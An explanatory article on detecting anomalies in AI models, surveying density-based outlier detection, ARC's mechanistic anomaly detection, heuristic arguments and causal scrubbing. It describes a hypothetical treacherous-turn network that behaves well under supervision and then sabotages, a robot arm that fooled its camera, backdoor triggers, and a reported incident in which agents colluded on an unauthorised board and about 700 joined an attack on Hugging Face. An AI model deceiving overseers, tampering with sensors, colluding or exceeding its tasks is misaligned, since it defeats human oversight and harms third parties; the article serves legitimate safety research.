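# Defining and detecting anomalies in AI models: precise definitions, reference models and learning from examples

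## What an anomaly detector for an AI model is asked to do

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding cases in data that depart from normal. Banks run anomaly detectors on card payments, and factories run them on machine readings. An anomaly detector for an AI model takes in measurements of the trained model at work and flags when it departs from its normal behaviour. Researchers in AI safety want such detectors because they expect people to rely on models whose outputs nobody can check one by one. The version they discuss most, mechanistic anomaly detection, began at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests.

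The models in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies and adds those numbers using its weights, applies a simple fixed operation to the results, and repeats this in each layer until the last one gives the output. The output may be a label for the photograph, the next word of a text, or a command to a motor, which people call the model's action. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a large set of examples.

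The network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Anyone who runs the network on their own machines can record every activation, but recording them isn't enough to know what they all mean.

A distribution of inputs is a source of inputs, together with how often each kind appears. Photographs from a traffic camera in Oslo, for example, form a different distribution from photographs taken by one in Cairo. People usually test a model on one distribution and then use it on a somewhat different one, and this difference causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

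A correct output doesn't show how the network arrived at it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that outputs "airplane". It may do so because the picture has the features of an airplane, or because someone has trained it to give that label whenever a small checkerboard pattern appears. If the picture with the checkerboard also shows an airplane, the label is right and checking it reveals nothing wrong. Fully working out how a large network operates internally is still out of reach, as Keenan and colleagues point out, so a detector only has to flag that an unusual mechanism is active. People can then look at the case more closely.

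### The diamond in the vault

Most of this literature uses an example from ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In it, a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, a camera and a vast number of devices for stopping thieves. The owner can see the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system operates them. The main part of that system is a predictor, a neural network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge predicted footage as good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty, and a second model learns to imitate those judgments. A search procedure then goes through candidate action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best score.

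The weakness is that the score depends on footage, while the owner cares about the diamond itself. A person can follow some action sequences, but others are far too complicated, and one of those might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The footage would look right in either case, so the human judges would approve it. More cameras would help somewhat, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that defeat those too, and because they dislike a situation in which the owner keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

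The predictor's activations ought to differ between the tampered case and the honest one, even where the predicted pictures are identical. To predict correctly what the camera will show with a screen in front of it, the network has to compute something that depends on the screen. For example, if the screen is badly placed and leaves a strip of the real room visible, an accurate prediction will include the strip. This is an intuition about how a good predictor would have to work, and nobody has proved it for real networks, but it is why a detector seems possible.

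### The failures that a detector should catch

The screen in front of the camera is a case of sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without the good outcome they are supposed to show. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls a crude case from an experiment at OpenAI. Researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it were grasping the ball. Anyone who knows this trick can spot it, but the worry is about tampering too elaborate for people to detect.

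The other failure is the treacherous turn, in which a model that behaved well while supervised acts against its supervisors once it expects to succeed. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the 2022 post that set out the research programme, illustrates it with a network trained to predict videos. In the example, training happens to produce a network that selects whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The network predicts accurately during training because it would not survive training otherwise. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. It passes every test before deployment, and it would have passed more tests of the same kind.

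In both cases the supervisors cannot describe the bad behaviour in advance. Filan (2023), interviewing ARC's Mark Xu, introduced the subject by asking whether one can detect bad behaviour in an AI system without knowing exactly what it looks like. An anomaly detector can work without that description by characterising the normal cases, which are plentiful, and flagging whatever departs from them.

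Sensor tampering and a treacherous turn put different demands on an anomaly detector. A system may tamper with its sensors many times and do only modest harm, so a detector that catches most instances would still be useful. A treacherous turn might do all its damage at once, so the detector has to work the first time. The Alignment Research Center suggests that when the detector flags an input, the operators could shut the system down and retrain it on that input. It concedes that this would be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people could not properly supervise the flagged case even after being alerted to it.

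### Trusted examples, untrusted inputs and no labels

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, in *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, state the task in a form that covers both failures. They start with a function f, in practice a neural network, and two distributions of inputs, one trusted and one untrusted. They assume that f behaves normally on all the trusted inputs, but it handles some of the untrusted ones anomalously. The person building the detector has f, a set of trusted examples, and possibly a set of untrusted inputs with no labels to show which are anomalous. The finished detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous.

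For the vault, f could be the predictor followed by a check on whether the predicted footage shows the diamond. The trusted examples would be situations where people are sure nobody tampered with anything, for instance because they devised the action sequence themselves and understand what each step does. The untrusted inputs would be the long action sequences that the search procedure finds.

Calling the trusted examples normal is a substantial assumption. If they include a few cases of tampering that nobody noticed, a detector built from them will treat that kind of tampering as normal. People can also only vouch for cases they understand, so the trusted examples will tend to be the easy ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built this into their experiments by drawing the trusted examples from the easiest quarter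 of their questions and the test cases from the hardest quarter.

Whether a detector should flag an input also depends on the model f. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes its task from ordinary outlier detection for this reason. An input outlier is an input that is unusual compared with the trusted examples, but a model may handle it normally, and may also handle an ordinary-looking input abnormally. If two networks receive the same photograph and only one has a hidden response to something in it, a detector should flag the photograph for that network and not for the other.

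If the untrusted inputs were labelled, anomaly detection would be a standard supervised learning problem. Researchers could train a classifier on several thousand inputs marked "normal" or "anomalous", then test it on labelled inputs held out from training. They would not need to define an anomaly, because each label would already show whether an input is anomalous.

More effort would not produce such labels. When tampering succeeds, the labellers see a diamond on the screen and write "normal". If the failure is a treacherous turn, there may be no instance to label until the first one happens.

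People can label easy cases, but training on those labels may not produce correct answers on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues consider training an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using only scenarios simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different reporters would do perfectly on that training set. One translates what the predictor has computed about the room into an answer, while the other answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. They agree on every labelled case and differ only when the footage is misleading, so the labels do not favour the first.

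The task may be easier than this in practice. Jenner and colleagues mention that developers might have records of failed tampering, or might construct fake anomalies, and would certainly want to use them. The question is then whether tampering that fooled people resembles tampering that didn't.

The builder may also have unlabelled untrusted inputs, which can help. Johnston and colleagues call the setting "offline" when the builder can use a batch of unlabelled test inputs to make the detector, and "online" when the builder has only the trusted examples. They liken the offline setting to a low-stakes deployment in which a developer collects bad cases as they arise and improves the detector over time. The online setting matches the treacherous turn, where the detector has to catch the first case.

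### Counting the errors

Most detectors score each case by how suspicious it is and flag every case that scores above some threshold. A false positive is a normal case that the detector flags, and a missed detection is an anomalous case that it does not flag.

Suppose a detector ranks twelve cases, ten normal and two anomalous, from 1 (least suspicious) to 12 (most suspicious). The anomalous cases rank 10 and 12 and a normal case ranks 11, so no threshold separates all the anomalous cases from the normal ones. If the operator flags everything from rank 10 up, the detector catches both anomalies and raises one false alarm. The false positive rate, the share of normal cases flagged, is then one in ten, or 10%. If the operator flags only rank 12, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the detector misses one of the two anomalies.

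Because the operator chooses the threshold, researchers often want a single number that measures the ranking itself. The usual one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores above a randomly chosen normal one. The twelve cases give 2 × 10 = 20 pairs of an anomalous case with a normal one. The anomaly at rank 12 outranks all ten normal cases and the anomaly at rank 10 outranks nine, so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues report AUROC for their detectors on language models.

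A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may be less useful in deployment than its score suggests, because anomalies are presumably rare and the AUROC doesn't account for how rare. If a model handles a million normal cases a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 10% would flag 100,000 of them. Someone has to examine or block those cases, and operators facing that many false alarms will eventually raise the threshold and miss more of the real anomalies.

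### The missing definition

Computing a false positive rate or an AUROC requires knowing which cases are anomalous. In an experiment, the experimenters know this because they planted the anomalies themselves. Outside experiments there are no such labels, and somebody has to decide what counts as an anomaly, because the task as stated relies on a boundary between normal and anomalous cases without defining it.

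The trusted examples alone cannot determine which new inputs are anomalous. Keenan and colleagues say that the trusted set serves to define normal behaviour, and it does in the sense that it supplies examples of it. But every new input differs from all the trusted examples in some respect, as do the activations it produces, so somebody still has to specify which differences make an input anomalous.

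Jenner and colleagues write that the field lacks a well-defined problem statement, because what counts as a mechanistic anomaly rests on intuitive judgment, and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned to base its own definition on the concept of "explanation", but admitted in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of that concept. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's views and not the organisation's, says that ARC's hope sounds sensible in English but that nobody has still turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. By his account, many of his colleagues remain optimistic, though ARC has mostly deprioritised the work.

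There are three candidate definitions of an anomaly. The first is an input, or a set of activations, that would seldom occur among the trusted examples. The second, proposed by ARC, is an output that the model produces for a different reason than on the trusted examples, where a formal account of explanation would define "reason". The third uses a second model that is slow but trusted, and defines an anomaly as any case where the inspected model's answer differs from the one the trusted model would have given.

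## Anomaly as a rare input or a rare activation

In 1980 the statistician Douglas Hawkins described an outlier as an observation so different from the others that we suspect a different mechanism produced it. If an outdoor thermometer reads 14, 15 and 13 degrees and then 400, the sensor has probably broken. Hawkins used "mechanism" to mean the process that generates the data, such as the weather or a faulty sensor, not the inner workings of a neural network.

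His definition describes fairly well what people want from an anomaly detector, but it leaves open how to measure the difference between observations and how large that difference has to be. If the thermometer had read 31 degrees, two careful people could have disagreed about whether the reading was an anomaly. A programmer has to replace the suspicion with a quantity that a computer can calculate, usually the rarity of the input or of the activations it produces.

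### Density below a threshold

Counting how often each value occurs works for a die but not for a layer with several thousand activations, which almost never produces the same list of numbers twice. Statisticians therefore use probability density, which is the probability that a value falls in a small region divided by the size of that region.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a definition. Normal data come from a distribution Q, and a background measure µ assigns a size to every region of the space. The density h(x) is the probability Q assigns to a small region around x, divided by that region's size under µ. A point x is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a chosen threshold above zero. In practice Q is unknown, so the detector's builder has to estimate the density from trusted examples.

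The threshold ρ controls how many normal cases the detector flags, but the choice of µ also matters because h depends on it. Steinwart and colleagues stress that µ and ρ together model the anomalies. Many popular algorithms implicitly use a uniform µ, so intervals of equal length, or regions of equal volume, count as equally large.

A theorem in the same paper makes clearer what µ stands for. It concerns a classifier trained on a mixture of trusted examples, labeled "normal", and artificial points drawn at random from µ, labeled "anomalous", with ρ artificial points for each trusted example. Steinwart and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier labels a point normal exactly when h(x) is above ρ. With ρ = 0.2, for example, the mixture has five trusted examples for every artificial point, so the two kinds are equally common where h(x) = 0.2.

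So flagging low-density points amounts to separating normal data from imaginary anomalies distributed according to µ. Choosing the background measure µ means guessing where anomalies will fall. Even choosing the uniform measure means assuming that they are equally likely to fall anywhere.

### The same data in different units

Suppose that normal values of a quantity X lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Values near 0 are the rarest, with 1% of cases below 0.1 and 19% above 0.9. A detector with the threshold ρ = 0.2 flags every case where X is at most 0.1, so its false positive rate is 1%.

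Now suppose an engineer records Z = X⁴ instead. This loses no information, because X can be recovered by taking the fourth root. But the same 1% of cases that had X below 0.1 now have Z below 0.0001, and their average density in that short interval is 100. The density of Z is 1/(2√z), which is very high near 0 and falls to 0.5 at 1. A detector that flags the least dense 1% of cases will now flag those where X is above about 0.995, which were the most normal cases when the engineer recorded X. If the engineer had recorded X², the density would be 1 everywhere and no value would be rarer than any other.

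In general, the new density equals the old one divided by the rate at which the recoding stretches the space at that point. For X⁴ the rate is 4x³, so the new density is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²) = 1/(2√z).

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) assume that the detector has the exact density of the normal data, so estimation error cannot explain a failure. They propose that, with unlimited data, a detector should give the same verdict on a case before and after any continuous, reversible recoding, since the recoding keeps all the information about the case. Detectors based on density violate this principle. For practically any density and any chosen ranking of cases, Le Lan and Dinh construct a reversible recoding under which the densities follow that ranking.

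Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance, for instance by requiring the recoded data to follow a bell curve, does not prevent this. According to a second theorem, in two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any outlier there is a recoding that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

Le Lan and Dinh grant that people seldom recode data to fool a detector, but they point out that the original coding was arbitrary too. Camera makers choose how a sensor responds to light, and software then compresses and resizes the picture. In their example with ordinary pixels, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey that is hard to tell from black. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones, but a density threshold flags only the grey. This is because the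 black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the range of the white pixels, so black and white have the same density.

The same problem arises with the numbers a neural network computes. A classifier's confidence in a label can be recorded as a probability p or as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and each can be calculated from the other. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the trusted examples, no level of confidence is rarer than another. In log-odds, the density at each point is p(1 − p), so very high and very low confidence become rare and middling confidence becomes common. Multiplying all the activations by a constant wouldn't change which are rarest, because it changes every density by the same factor, but networks apply operations that stretch some ranges more than others, which can change the ranking.

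Le Lan and Dinh find it more promising to state the background distribution explicitly. The detector then scores each case by the ratio of its density under normal data to its density under the background. Recoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ranking no longer depends on the units. But someone has to choose the background distribution, and that choice is again a guess about where anomalies lie.

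### Typical sets

Even in fixed units, samples can almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) form a point in 1,000-dimensional space. The density is highest at the origin, where all the numbers are 0. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √1000, or about 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between about 29.5 and 33.7 from the origin.

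In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6. Samples still almost never land near the origin, because there is very little volume there and the volume at a given distance grows extremely fast with distance. A detector with a density threshold would therefore rate the origin as the most normal point, even though a statistician would find a list of 1,000 zeros suspicious.

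Researchers responded with the idea of a typical set. The version used for single cases flags a point if the logarithm of its density is more than some margin above or below the average log density of normal data. This test flags the origin because its density is too high.

This repairs the example but requires another choice, of what to measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ask why one should judge a point by its distance from the origin. The average of its 1,000 coordinates is another possible measure. It is close to 0 for nearly every sample, so by that measure the origin is typical. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies about 31.6 from the origin and so passes the distance test, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations from 0. Which of the two points is anomalous therefore depends on the measure chosen.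 The recoding problem also remains, because Le Lan and Dinh's theorems cover typical sets.

### House numbers that a model rated above its own training data

An experiment on image models made the weakness of density widely known. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) used Glow, a generative model that learns to estimate the density of its training images and can also produce new ones. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed densities for photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images.

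The house numbers got higher densities than CIFAR-10 photographs held out from training. They averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, against 3.464 for the photographs. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes the density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher densities to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reported the same reversal. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

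Several explanations followed. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, mainly learn how neighbouring pixels are related. That knowledge applies to house numbers as well as trucks, so it does little to separate them. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) started from the fact that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may not coincide. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin, but its samples almost never fall near there.

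Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to estimation error. They argue that one would not expect to draw a picture of a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, however many pictures one drew. Its true density should therefore be zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh dispute that the true density is zero, since adding even the slightest random noise to the photographs gives every image a density greater than zero.

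The two positions are compatible, since Glow's estimates may well have been poor and even a perfect estimate would depend on the units. Newer models have not settled the matter. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator. It detected unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on photographs of textures.

### A test needs an alternative

Statisticians have known since the 1930s why rarity alone is an inadequate test for anomalies. Suppose an observation has density p if the case is normal and density q if it is not. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, at any given false positive rate, no test catches more anomalies than one that flags the observations with the lowest ratio p/q. This test requires both densities, but trusted examples give information only about p.

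In the example with density 2x, if anomalies are spread evenly over X, the ratio is 2x and the best test flags values near 0. If anomalies are instead spread evenly over X⁴, their density over X is 4x³, the ratio is 1/(2x²), and the best test flags values near 1. Recording X in different units gave the same two verdicts, and each is correct for a different kind of anomaly.

A detector can improve when its model of normal data gets worse. Li and colleagues take normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density falls off equally on both sides of 0, so a density threshold raises false alarms on low values, where there are hardly any anomalies. The AUROC with this model is about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the normal data very badly, but it then ranks higher values as more anomalous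 throughout the data, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that any detector that scores each case separately does no better than guessing against some anomalous distributions, even if it has the exact distribution of normal data. The proof rearranges probability among cases that get the same score. For example, all six faces of a fair die have probability 1/6, so a detector that scores each throw by its probability gives every throw the same score. If someone swaps in a loaded die that always lands on four, the detector can't detect the swap. A person who saw twenty throws in a row would notice, but a detector meant to stop a treacherous turn has to work from the first case alone.

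Their theorem rules out a detector that works against everything, but leaves open whether one could learn to detect some restricted class of anomalies from normal examples. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study this task with the standard theory of learning from examples, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as one likes to the best achievable error once it has enough data. They find a necessary condition for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable, and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They also note that some assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may fail in practice, so detectors may still work.

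*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive when uniform learnability is relaxed to non-uniform learnability, and it gives algorithms for the learnable cases. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every problem in the class, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. Under the weaker requirement, a builder who doesn't know which problem they face also doesn't know in advance how many trusted examples will be enough.

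### What a classifier's activations leave out

Rarity might be easier to detect in a network's activations than in raw pixels. Training organises activations around the content of the image, so an unfamiliar object should produce unfamiliar activations. Li and colleagues tested this, along with the related idea that a network should be less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching about 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs and scored each picture by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations, a measure of how far they lie from those of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The network had not learned features that separate cats from dogs, since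 distinguishing cats from airplanes and trucks did not require them.

A better measure of distance cannot recover information that the activations lack. To estimate how much was missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained another classifier to separate the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. The hardest unfamiliar images still remained partly mixed with the familiar ones. With the largest network they tried, which its developers had trained on data from across the internet, the added classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

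Even when the activations contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, irrelevant differences often obscured it. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in the activations raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others.

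The network's own confidence did no better. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as normal. On average across 14 classifiers and three collections of unfamiliar images, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. When they repeated the test with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, about 95% of the examples from an unfamiliar dataset passed. A classifier's confidence only measures how much better an input fits one known class than the others, so a classifier trained on cars and trucks can label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

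Training the network with an extra category for everything else doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues taught a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with skyscrapers. Fake anomalies may likewise help a detector catch only real anomalies that resemble them.

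These experiments test the detection of input outliers, so a detector designed to find abnormal behaviour could do badly on them and still do its own task well. When the first network labels a dog "cat", it may well be processing the dog just as it processes cats. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that larger networks with broader training generally do better. Still, their results show that ordinary-looking activations are weak evidence that an input is ordinary.

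### Rare and harmless, common and harmful

Li and colleagues give an example of a rare input that nobody would want to flag. A collection of pictures covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the pictures and each cat breed 5%. A model that has learned the frequency of every breed will rate any dog as a hundred times rarer than any cat. Those ratings are useless if the aim is to find pictures of other animals. Recording only "dog" or "cat" solves the problem, but choosing that description requires already knowing that species matters and breed doesn't.

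The right description is harder to choose for a language model. A question in Faroese would be rare in most sets of trusted examples, and its activations would probably be unusual too, though the question would nearly always be harmless. The builder could remove this false alarm by ignoring the language of the input. But if somebody has trained the model to misbehave whenever it reads Faroese, the detector needs to take the language into account.

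A harmful act can also be common, as in a July 2026 incident described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems, reports that a group of AI agents at OpenAI were supposed to work separately on a test of their hacking skills, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of those (58%) joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. METR warns that it had to leave much of its analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable.

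A detector that used this group's activity as its reference for normal behaviour would have treated joining the attack as normal and staying out of it as anomalous, because joining was more common. The proportion also depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the same 700 were at most a few per cent of the total, although the attack was equally harmful whichever way one counts.

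A defender of the density definition can reply that rarity should be measured against the trusted examples, which should not contain any attacks. If OpenAI had built a detector from earlier runs that people had checked, the attack might well have stood out. This is a reasonable reply, but the protection then comes from people's choice of which runs to trust, and the detector would still flag harmless behaviour that was new in July. Regularly adding recent activity to the trusted examples could reduce those false alarms, but unless somebody checked the additions, they could include the attack itself.

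## Anomaly as an unusual reason for an output

Rarity is a poor guide to harm, so Paul Christiano's 2022 definition for the Alignment Research Center is based on why the model produces an output. A mechanistic anomaly is an output that the model produces for a different reason than it produces its outputs on the trusted examples.

In Christiano's version of the task, the function f gives a number for each input, such as how safe the diamond looks in the predicted footage. On the set D of trusted examples, f varies around its average, E[f]. The score of a new input x* differs from this average by f(x*) − E[f]. The task is to work out how much of this difference comes from the same reasons that make f vary on D.

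Suppose plans for guarding the vault score 60 points on average, and the scores vary mainly because the diamond is sometimes in full view and sometimes half in shadow. A new plan scores 95. If the view of the diamond accounts for 33 of the 35 extra points, the model is scoring this plan in much the same way as the others. If the view accounts for only 5, the other 30 come from something that had little effect on the scores of the trusted examples.

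Odd inputs and unusual reasons can occur separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Usual reason | Unusual reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | On a quiet night, the predicted footage shows the diamond because the diamond is there. | A model that behaves well only while the day number is below 50 receives a routine request on day 50. |
| **Odd input** | A model adds two numbers larger than any it met in training, using the same method as before. | A long, strange action sequence puts a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted footage shows the picture on the screen. |

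The day-50 model comes from Filan's interview with Xu. The model runs the same check every day, but its training covers only the first 40 days. A request on day 50 may differ from earlier requests by a single number, so a detector of input outliers could easily miss it. Xu answers that any explanation of the model's good behavior in training must include the fact that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation no longer applies.

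Looking for outliers among the activations is different from looking for an unusual reason for an output. Neyman points out that a simple outlier test treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. The relevant feature might also be a combination, such as the product of three activations, which can be unusual even when none of the three is. Neyman says ARC aims to find the features that explain the model's good performance on D, then check whether they also explain its performance on x*.

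### What an explanation has to be

There are two ways to explain why a predictor's footage keeps showing a diamond that stays put. One is that engineers trained the predictor to match real footage, and real diamonds stay put. Christiano calls this a teleological explanation. It doesn't help a detector, because it applies equally well to tampering. A predictor trained to match camera footage will also match footage of a screen placed in front of the camera.

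A mechanistic explanation uses the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs to show how the computation produces the pattern. Once training is over, the weights and the input determine the output, so the explanation should not need to mention training.

The explanation can differ between networks that give identical predictions. One predictor might represent a diamond as a basic object and assume that objects persist. Another might simulate light reflecting off atoms, in which case the diamond looks stable because its atoms keep roughly the same arrangement.

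Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, but the second predictor's usual explanation fails because the atoms did not stay where they were. Christiano argues that it would fail even if the fake were a perfect atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance carefully designed to restore the arrangement. He suspects that any theft of the diamond would make the normal explanation fail.

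A detector needs a kind of explanation that is weaker than a proof but still precise enough for a computer to use. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from the weights of a large network that objects in its predictions persist. Interpretability research, which studies how networks produce their outputs, has no ready-made explanation of this kind. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of that field, says that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic units that make them up. ARC and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have each proposed a formal version of this weaker kind of explanation.

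### Heuristic arguments

ARC's version comes from the way mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But they are not independent, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

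Under the presumption of independence, we estimate the average of a product as the product of the averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y], until someone gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. Heuristic arguments supply such reasons. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

Christiano and colleagues analyze a small circuit with three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates outputs 1, and each gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, which makes them agree more often, and the true probability is 2/8. An argument based on the shared input would lower the estimate and partly explain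 why the circuit outputs 1 so rarely. Trying all eight possible inputs would give 2/8 without explaining why.

Xu describes the same procedure for a neural network. The estimator starts with the average of each input and works through the layers, treating all quantities as independent. This should be fairly accurate for a network with random weights, but it fails where quantities are related. For example, if an activation is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is 0, and multiplying the averages gives 0 for its square, which is actually always 1. A heuristic argument would correct this by having the estimator also track how much the activation varies. ARC hopes that, for a trained network, a collection of such corrections would amount to an explanation. Millions of pixels would almost never form a diamond if they were independent, and the argument would show which relations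 among activations make a diamond likely.

No one has yet written down a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, for instance that its estimates add up properly, agree with proofs and don't change in response to irrelevant arguments. They know of no estimator with all six, and they could state two of them only informally. Their own proposed estimator often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. They also want an estimator to reject spurious arguments but have no definition of "spurious".

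A valid argument can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof moved the estimate further from the true value. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore usually push the estimate in the wrong direction.

The requirements for heuristic estimators were still under discussion in 2024, when *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposed another one, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on that paper still lists mechanistic anomaly detection as a possible application.

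### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) swaps activations to test a hypothesis about how a network computes something. Suppose a network receives three numbers and must compute whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis might be that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.

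The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other without changing the answer. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, choosing the replacements at random, then measures how well the network still performs.

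The result measures how much of the behaviour a hypothesis explains. Redwood Research tested a detailed hypothesis about a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and it preserved 72% of the network's performance. Their first hypothesis about how a two-layer language model continues repeated patterns in text preserved only 35%, but after several revisions it preserved 86%.

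Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, which is a serious limitation in the vault case. If the trusted examples are free of tampering, the diamond is in the room whenever the footage shows it there. The hypothesis that part of the predictor tracks whether the diamond is in the room will then do exactly as well as the hypothesis that it tracks whether the footage shows the diamond there.

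Redwood Research also describes false or incomplete hypotheses that pass the test. They worked on a more flexible version, which permits swaps between activations that are only approximately equivalent. However, they found several ways to combine two hypotheses into one and no obvious reason to prefer any of them. An anomaly detector that adds and removes reasons would need a way to choose between these.

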